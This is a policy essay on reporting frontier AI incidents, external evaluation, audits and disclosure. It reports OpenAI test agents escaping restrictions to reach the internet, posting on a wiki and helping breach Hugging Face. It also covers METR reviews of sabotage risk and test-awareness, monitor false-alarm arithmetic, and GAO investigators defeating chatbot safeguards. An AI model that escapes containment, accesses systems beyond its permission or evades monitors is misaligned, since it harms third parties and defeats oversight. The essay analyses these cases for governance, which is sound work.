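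TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, so it isn't certain that OpenAI filed it only after the exposure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story, says that company officials learned of the activity weeks before the public did but kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. If they knew more than 15 days before filing, OpenAI missed even the Code's longest deadline, assuming any of its deadlines applied.

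It isn't obvious that a reportable incident occurred. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. OpenAI classified the episode as "misalignment" and said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting it. Companies usually treat misalignment as a research problem. Researchers collect examples, study them and perhaps publish a paper months later. That approach is reasonable when a model cheats on a maths test.

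Treating an event as a research finding is much less reasonable when the model acts on someone else's property. If a human intruder had got round a restriction and posted thousands of messages on DseWiki, the owner would have called it a security incident. Inside the company, the label determines who hears about the event and how soon. A security incident normally goes to people who can shut something down and to lawyers who track reporting deadlines, whereas a research finding may go no further than the team that made it. Something similar seems to have happened in May, when a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission but the leaders of the July response didn't learn what it meant.

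The case also influenced the debate over voluntary disclosure. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who has campaigned for AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had answered the EU while stonewalling Congress, and whether this proved that disclosure must be mandatory. The first question remains open. The case suggests that a legal duty to disclose isn't enough without a clear definition, since OpenAI was subject to the AI Act the whole time.

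Outsiders are unlikely to find enough incidents to make up for vague reporting rules. The researchers could find the agents' posts because the wiki was public, but they couldn't have seen the message board inside OpenAI. Even on public sites, outsiders can seldom tell who is responsible. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers hadn't linked most of the new sites to any company. A developer could fairly easily check its own records for such a site, but it would need a reason to look.

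### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Until 11 July, the agents' activity at OpenAI was arguably a series of near misses. Under the Code, a company's report on a serious incident includes information about any near misses that appear to be connected to the incident. This helps investigators explain an accident afterwards but doesn't cover near misses that no accident has followed. In the state laws, only the fourth kind of critical safety incident covers anything similar.

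Arnold and Llerena propose instead that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. This would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control and theft of a model would qualify even if nobody was hurt. They think that because the first report would be short, it could cover many more events than current laws do, and that legislators could keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

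The team's observation in May would very probably have met this test, because agents had got past a barrier in a way OpenAI hadn't expected. Under a 15-day limit, a report on the events of 26 May would have been due on 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

The main burden is the number of events someone would have to examine. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It disclosed break-ins at three companies, or about one for every 47,000 records. Automated monitors can do most of the reading, but Küsters warns that even a good monitor may be of little practical use if the behaviour it looks for is rare.

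Suppose a company runs 10 million agent tasks a month, and the agents do something dangerous in 100 of them. Its monitor catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless tasks. That produces about 10,000 false alarms a month, so fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. If checking each alert takes ten minutes, the company needs about ten people working full time. A government office that received the unchecked alerts would need the same number for every developer it supervised.

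OpenAI is more optimistic about monitoring. Its August account reported that the system it now uses to read models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran this check already knowing what had happened, and it didn't say how many false alarms the system produces. OpenAI has also changed how it handles the most severe alerts, and staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. A reporting rule could put a similar burden on companies by requiring a brief notice whenever they can't rule out a serious failure within a few days.

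To keep reporting manageable, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies save most near misses for a periodic report, and combine and anonymise the less important ones. During an emergency, a company could send a simple notice and supply the details later. They also worry that companies that disclose voluntarily will attract more scrutiny than those that don't, and that a duty triggered by a company's own assessment gives it a reason to assess less. They propose minimum requirements for all companies, though a company that searches thoroughly would still have more to report than a careless one.

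A broad reporting test would also depend on staff recognising the significance of what they saw. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in a hacking test had improvised a message board, but still advised that the test did not need to stop. They might also have thought the discovery wouldn't change anyone's view of the risk. Regulators could reduce this problem by adding a list of events that always require a notice, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that should have blocked it, or gaining administrator access that nobody had given it. The events of late May and early July would both have been on that list. Any such list will become outdated as models change, which is one reason Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to revise the reporting rules without a new statute.

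## Checks by outside evaluators, government testers and auditors

The company under scrutiny writes its own incident reports, which gives them the same weakness as system cards and Model Reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outsiders still have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

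### Retesting, reviewing and auditing

An outsider can test the model again, review the evidence and reasoning behind the company's conclusion, or audit whether the company followed its own framework. People often call all three "auditing", but each requires different access. In the earlier hospital example, the company's model took over a simulated hospital network in 1 of 20 attempts with safeguards on, and the company judged the cyber risk acceptable.

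An evaluator needs access to the model itself to retest it, preferably before release and in a version without safeguards. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time for many attempts. If the true success rate with safeguards on is 5%, the evaluator needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

A reviewer, who might never use the model, would ask whether the simulated network resembles a real hospital's and whether one success in 20 supports the word "acceptable". To judge this, the reviewer needs raw results, transcripts, any passages the company cut from the public version, and staff who will answer questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators need this kind of background information as well as the model, which is a problem when the developer wants to keep both secret.

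An auditor would want dated records showing when the company ran each test, who approved the release and what the framework said that day. An auditor checking these records could have caught the evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late, but would not question a limit that was far too lax.

Developers tend to describe outside checks as support for their own work. A report from the industry association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), lists the benefits of using them "where appropriate", which include confirming safety claims, adding independence of method and supplementing expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise presents them as additional evidence. These checks are useful, but a company that buys them can still release its model whatever the evaluator concludes.

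### What the Code requires

The Code requires retesting. In the European Commission's published text, Appendix 3.5 tells signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks as part of the full assessment, in addition to the company's own tests. There are two exemptions:

- The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Among other conditions, it must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
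- The company can't find a qualified evaluator, although it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exemption makes sense while few organisations can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or could escape human control. But using it has few consequences for the company, because the company decides how much the extra uncertainty matters.

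Evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models, protect their own systems and agree to keep commercial secrets. They must also be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. An evaluator paid for one project might still be independent, but it would be hard to say the same of a firm that earned most of its income from one developer.

The company has to give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, its internal signals, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant information about training and past results, and enough computing power to repeat their tests. The Code's example of 20 business days applies to outside evaluators too. The company may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers if doing so would undermine the tests, unless the evaluators expressly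 agree. Otherwise it could learn the questions and prepare the next model for them.

Measure 3.5 of the Code extends outside testing beyond a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators for testing the model or publishing findings, for example by suing them or closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

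Evaluators must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, but the company can't use that procedure to delay publication by more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If an evaluator reported a flaw on Monday 2 November 2026, the company could delay publication until about 14 December. Six weeks is a reasonable time to fix a filter. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk, and the company makes the first judgement about whether a case is exceptional.

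None of this requires a signatory to let independent experts examine its reasoning. The AI Office can examine it when reading the Model Report, but the office's conclusions may never become public.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic has let METR review its reasoning and publish the results. In a pilot in October 2025, METR (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage the company's work in ways that led to catastrophe. Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 followed in 2026.

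METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is more critical. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it couldn't easily replace Anthropic's own entry-level researchers. Most of the tests designed to measure this were already too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

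METR found several problems with the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would have appeared to agree unanimously that the model could not replace the researcher, even though 40% is far from "very low". The survey's title and wording also suggested that Anthropic expected to rule the danger out.

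Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it received only summaries of those conversations.

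The main direct effect of METR's review on the report was a more accurate description of one person's survey answer. METR had expected Anthropic to make this correction, and it published one review of the report as it stood in April and an updated one that assumed the correction. In the updated review, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic had presented its evidence, but it still considered the evidence inadequate.

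METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of customer use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the risk report alone. A reviewer working before the release would not have had the evidence from months of public use, and so might well have disagreed with Anthropic.

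The review's timing also limited its usefulness. METR began the official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. Anthropic's staff were already using the more capable Claude Mythos Preview when the review began, and neither the report nor the review covered it.

For the other review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared five passages redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought publishing the passages would disadvantage Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding, although METR would have released some information from one of them. Few other outsiders could have judged this, because it requires reading the redacted text.

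The private correspondence also revealed flaws that Anthropic's report didn't mention. A scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had done a basic human check of those. Another experiment tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, but because of problems with the method, Anthropic had probably overstated the model's ability. This slightly reassured METR about that ability, but also made it slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

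METR accepted that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about the alignment tests, which it thought the model might have recognised as tests. In its summary of the first version it reviewed, METR (2026) added that there might be other misbehaviour that nobody had detected.

METR did the review of automated research under a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic check it before publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but it also had a general right to veto the review. METR hopes to limit that right to redactions in future, because a veto means readers see only the reviews a company is willing to release. Anthropic reduced this problem by allowing METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

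These reviews have not become routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) recommended that it request one next time. People can still criticise the published documents without an invitation. MCNAIR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's biological risk decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 and urged the company to develop new tests with outsiders. But MCNAIR could say only that "to our knowledge" the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May.

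### Whether companies act on the findings

An outside evaluation reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, looked for public evidence that such evaluations make a difference. It collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

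The researchers classified 211 findings, a minority of the total, as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described what might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had attributed it to the finding.

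The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% can include warnings that companies acted on, because the study counts a fix as a response only if the company itself documented it and linked it to the evaluator's finding. For example, the updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI gave SecureBio would not count unless OpenAI did both.

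Even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 significant findings, 77 would still have gone without a proportionate response, and outsiders can't tell which ones. The researchers compared AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent. Requiring companies to answer each significant finding in writing would be an easy first step, because it would at least show whether a company had disagreed with the finding, fixed the problem without saying so, or neglected it.

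### Government testers and their access

Governments can fund their own tests of a model, but they may still need the developer's permission. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer by the minister Narayan (2026). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

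On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that people in Britain feared frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington.

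Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. According to Mint, a senior US official said the administration wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro when it published its article.

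The American reasoning is understandable for a model that can break into networks, since a few weeks' warning lets defenders repair their systems. But a second government's tests lose much of their value if they start after customers have the model. AISI kept some access. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and by November it had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy network. Its access seems to depend partly on which company made the model and what the White House wants at the time.

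The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026 that Congress had never formally authorised the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft bill would authorise the centre and allow it $100 million a year.

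The US centre's actual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August Congress started asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

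Critics worry that officials might alter or play down findings to please the industry. Others hope that closer contact with the president will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to detect interference in unpublished reports.

*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) transcribes a congressman's account of a June executive order that directs several departments to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. Some results may need to be classified, but the public then has only the developer's account of what the tests found.

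### Covert tests by Congress's auditors

In the spring of 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested four chatbots covertly, so it didn't need the developers' cooperation. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose widely used American products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The GAO randomly assigned two of them to a scenario involving a mass-casualty attack and two to a scenario involving an attack on the electrical grid.

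All four chatbots' safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts. Investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience to make plans, which the GAO judged largely viable. An actual attack would also depend on circumstances other than the information the chatbots supplied. The GAO withheld its methods and didn't reveal which chatbot produced which result.

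The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between products. These limits matter for estimating how often safeguards fail, but much less for showing that skilled investigators could defeat them, since one success is enough. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT had refused many requests or given safer answers, and asked where the details in the plans had come from. The GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

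No developer could delay these tests or decline to take part, and the GAO published its findings. But covert testers have only the access that customers have, so they can't examine a model before release, switch off its filters or read the developer's internal test results. The report also didn't come out until 18 November, at least five months after the tests, and companies had replaced several of their models by then.

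### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the result

Legislators and companies have proposed several ways to make outside checks more dependable. They differ most in how much control the developer keeps.

| Remedy | Status in December 2026 | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | In law; start in 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer first |
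| California's auditor registry | In law; agencies are preparing it | Probably the developer | The developer, from a state register | Depends on the audit |
| California's November proposals | Need legislation | Still open | The state would license the candidates | State regulators, without redactions |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The developer | The developer | Still open |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary in the US; Australian committee wants them | Depends on the agreement | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | Depends on the agreement |
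| Statutory access in the UK | Needs legislation | Taxpayers for AISI's tests; probably developers for other checks | Probably the regulator, or the developer under its rules | The regulator, and perhaps ministers |

Illinois has the firmest duty so far, because it requires large developers to undergo an annual audit. However, the audit only checks compliance, and the company hires the auditor. There are so few frontier developers that an audit firm might have only two as clients, and it would lose half its income from this work if a harsh report drove one away. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' own frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits, so a legal requirement should at least raise the minimum.

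California has focused on the auditors and evaluators themselves. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two new laws. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, and SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety. A register makes it harder to hire an unqualified or compromised auditor, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to hire an auditor.

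Recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom unveiled in November would add the missing duty by requiring large developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state-licensed organisations would carry out the checks, with sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would stop a company from hiding a bad result from regulators, who would still have to decide what to tell the public. The legislature has not yet adopted the recommendations.

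President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. The Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, keep the report private and still claim to honour the accord.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would be stricter. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. The evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours, so the government would learn of those risks even if the developer objected. But the bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, which could include the Illinois audits.

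Embedded evaluators work inside the company over a long period. Anthropic committed to hosting them in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see internal models and near misses that an annual auditor probably wouldn't. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May, for example, might have heard about the agents' message board and asked why nobody had stopped the tests. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff, and perhaps hope to work there one day, may become reluctant to embarrass it. The Associated Press also notes that the companies can limit independent evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

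Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee wants embedded evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities. The Australian government has separately announced that it will require developers to allow independent evaluation. Because most frontier developers train their models outside Australia, the committee suggests they could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

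The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, to whose chair de Zoete had written, wants Parliament to end AISI's dependence on goodwill. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of statutory access to models and of independent verification. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposes a new regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give evaluators meaningful access, and material changes to a system would trigger a new assessment.

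The committee would keep the regulator separate from AISI, which would supply technical evidence. This seems wise, because companies may speak more freely to scientists who can't punish them. It also lets the regulator make demands without risking the scientists' working relationships. The separation would weaken if AISI had to pass on everything it learned.

Statutory access would take the choice away from developers, but their governments could still object. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. If the White House asked a company to withhold a model that British law required it to share, the company could keep the model out of Britain. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a law covering models on the UK market would not have applied to it. The committee therefore also wants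 ministers to seek agreement on model access during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

Outside checks still need a source of funding that does not give the developer control over them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select, and proposes a clearinghouse to provide accreditation and funding. If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the evaluators, an evaluator would not lose its next contract over a harsh report. The clearinghouse would still need a law, or the developers' consent, to get its evaluators access to an unreleased model.

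## Arguments over who should see the findings

Paying evaluators from a common fund would make them more independent, but someone would still have to decide who may read their findings. The AI Office gets most of the detail, the public gets summaries, and California keeps confidential the summaries it receives about internal use. People who want wider disclosure argue from several different premises, and their arguments don't all justify sharing the findings with the same audience.

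### The case for showing outsiders

One argument for making the findings public is that people are entitled to know about serious dangers that others impose on them. If a model helps someone release a pathogen or shut down a power grid, most of the people harmed will never have agreed to the risk, and many will never have used the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports the point about consent by contrasting AI with seat belts. Drivers can lower their own risk by buckling up, but nobody can opt out of what a widely used model does to society. California's governor requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed an AI safety bill.

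This gives someone a duty to examine the findings on the public's behalf, but it doesn't mean everyone should see everything. An inspector can protect the people who live near a chemical plant without giving them the plant's security plans.

Another argument is that a company shouldn't assess its own products in private, because it has money at stake and an account that nobody else can check will tend to favour the product. Bommasani and colleagues cite examples from the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company described such projections as speculative.

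The comparison has limits. Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that AI companies have the same motives, and they note that many have published safety frameworks. Hiding results was only part of the problem in the tobacco and oil industries. Independent researchers had published strong evidence on smoking by the 1950s, and academics' climate projections agreed with ExxonMobil's. The companies did much of their damage by casting doubt on public evidence, which is why the California report calls for independent verification as well as disclosure. But secrecy probably matters more in AI, because outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, while doctors could count lung cancer cases without asking a tobacco company.

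Regulators also need several companies' findings to make sense of any one of them. A safety margin of 20% might look reasonable until an official learns that every other developer uses 100%. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to track developers' judgement calls over time, so that it can see which choices are common and which companies are consistently outliers. For this purpose, it is more useful for one reader to have all the reports than for many readers to have one each. Public comparison could add pressure, and Bommasani and colleagues expect companies to adopt better practices when customers and critics can see who has fallen behind.

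A fourth argument is that findings should reach people who could use them to reduce harm. Different companies' models often share weaknesses, so a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on many others. If only the first company knows, its rivals stay exposed. A hospital also stays exposed if nobody tells it that a model has learned to exploit a flaw in its software. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict agencies from passing on what they learn about internal use, since the federal government would probably have to handle any threat to national security. EU law is more flexible in one respect, because it lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

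For a company's promise to be enforced, the public has to see the promise and the enforcer has to see whether the company kept it. Employees are often the only witnesses, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a violation of law. Someone who reveals that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy may have no protection, because breaking a company policy may be legal. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed making it illegal for a company to lie about complying with its framework. An employee who exposed such a lie would then be reporting a crime or civil offence, and existing protections would apply.

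### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Anthropic made that proposal in July 2025 as part of a wider case for compulsory disclosure. It wanted the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, certify that they were following them, and release a system card with each model. Companies were already doing much of this voluntarily, and Anthropic argued that a law would stop them from withdrawing these disclosures as models became more powerful. It opposed rigid government standards, saying that evaluation methods go out of date within months. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) gives similar reasons for endorsing SB 53, which requires openness about risk but lets companies choose their safety measures. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 goes considerably further.

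OpenAI changed its position more abruptly. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes the company's September 2026 call for binding national rules as a reversal, and reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the California bills it endorsed the same day. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the new position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks. Lehane wanted democratic standards, independent verification and "meaningful transparency" instead.

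OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that large developers publish frameworks and risk reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets, and hire an independent auditor every year. Once the federal testing centre had enough expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before release. The developer would then have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Requiring that explanation would address the Belfer Center's complaint that companies seldom document any response to an adverse finding.

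OpenAI's plan gives the government information but little control. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. Bommasani and colleagues found that weak federal rules on tobacco had displaced stronger attempts by the states, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI does say that the federal law should build on the state laws and go further, but Congress might pass a weaker one.

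The June plan covered safety incidents only if they involved deployed models. After one of its unreleased models helped to attack Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked for broader rules. Lehane proposed that a developer promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security its model circumvents during development or testing, if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This would have helped Hugging Face, but it might not have covered the German wiki, because the restriction that the agents got round there may have been OpenAI's own and not the site's. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters story in The Business Times on the day of Lehane's statement, reported that OpenAI's agents had also used more than ten other websites that the company hadn't previously disclosed.

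### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could help attackers, for example by showing them which prompts defeat a filter. Bommasani and colleagues reply that a company can describe a risk in general terms without revealing the method, especially if other models have already demonstrated the same risk. For specific flaws, they recommend the computer security practice of warning those who can fix a flaw before publishing it. They add that secrecy is a poor defence because attackers find flaws for themselves.

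This reply works well for cyberattacks but badly for biology. A software company can patch a flaw in weeks, after which publishing the finding does little harm and may teach others something. People's bodies can't be fixed that way, so a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades. The objection therefore justifies permanent secrecy for a fairly small class of findings. It doesn't justify hiding the fact that a model reached a dangerous level. An attacker would learn from this only that the model might be worth trying, which has some value, but companies regularly advertise their models' abilities in biology and hacking.

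Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding safety findings. A competitor gains little from learning that a model failed a test for deception, but a full risk report might also include information it could gain a lot from, such as a new training method or the date of the next large training run. Bommasani and colleagues would have companies publish what rivals already know and give the rest to the government. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could also delay publication, for example by telling regulators how an internal model relates to its public ones and everyone else a little later.

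But information held by governments can leak too. Hackers have exposed millions of US security-clearance records, as the California report mentions, and an office that holds every developer's unredacted reports would be an obvious target. Bommasani and colleagues think that companies can share sensitive commercial information with a government at little risk, provided it has good information security. That condition would be hard for a small new agency to meet. Encrypting transfers and collecting less information would help. For the most dangerous material, officials could read documents on the company's premises without taking copies, much as the investigators from METR and Redwood Research read OpenAI's transcripts. The company would then hold the only copy, so the law would also have to forbid it from altering or deleting the record.

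The objection about cost is easier to answer. Companies already produce most of the information for their own use, according to Bommasani and colleagues, and governments can avoid asking for it twice in different formats. Charnock and colleagues expect reporting on internal models to cost most at the start, when a company has to list those models and set up a process, though they haven't measured this. The government's costs could be larger. One estimate puts the cost of compulsory cyber-incident reporting for American critical infrastructure at billions of dollars over ten years, but a frontier AI law covers far fewer organisations.

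NDTV reports that critics close to the White House also accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of lobbying for regulation that protects their dominance and raises smaller competitors' costs. The state laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from most duties, so this objection is weaker than it would be against rules for everyone. The exemption is more generous than the threshold of around $100 million that Anthropic floated in 2025. Compliance costs would still burden a company just above the $500 million threshold much more than Anthropic. Delay would probably hurt such a company more than paperwork if it had to wait for one of the few qualified evaluators while larger rivals had theirs on contract.

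Some critics doubt that the recipients could act on the findings. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay with a state agency that has limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without most of the benefit. Bommasani and colleagues describe a similar worry about "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces change. Both problems are real, but a weak agency is a reason to let more people read the reports. Citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and the California report recommends public disclosure partly because governments have limited resources.

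A strong agency creates the opposite danger, because officials could misuse what they learn. A government could leak an embarrassing test result to punish a company that had criticised it, or suppress one to help a company it favoured. The White House reportedly asked two companies to withhold their newest models from British testers, which shows how easily access can become political, even where the stated reason is security. Giving the same report to more than one body would make suppression harder, and publishing a summary on a fixed timetable would leave officials less to leak. American constitutional law also limits what the government can make a company say. Courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than a duty to express contested opinions. A test score would fit that description more easily than a statement that a risk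 is unacceptable.

The last objection is that disclosure rules punish honest companies, since one that searches hard for problems can look worse than a careless rival. In Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school warns that companies might hide vulnerabilities if reporting them automatically triggered penalties or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls. Manufacturers often know about a defect before anyone else could, so a good system gives them reasons to come forward and punishes them if they fail to act.

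Aviation offers a model, in which NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator so that people can admit mistakes to a body that doesn't punish them. A legislature could similarly penalise AI developers for concealing a problem but not for finding it. But a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee candour on its own. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines. A regulator's leniency also can't stop customers or investors from reacting to a published result. Since the 1980s, economists have studied what companies do when they face such reactions.

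### When readers should treat silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies may reveal bad results even if no law requires it. Suppose four companies test their models for safety and score 90, 70, 50 and 30. If none of them publishes its score, customers assume each model scored the average, 60. The companies with 90 and 70 look better if they publish, so they do. Customers now know that the two silent companies average 40, so the one with 50 publishes too. Customers can then infer that the last company scored 30, even if it stays silent.

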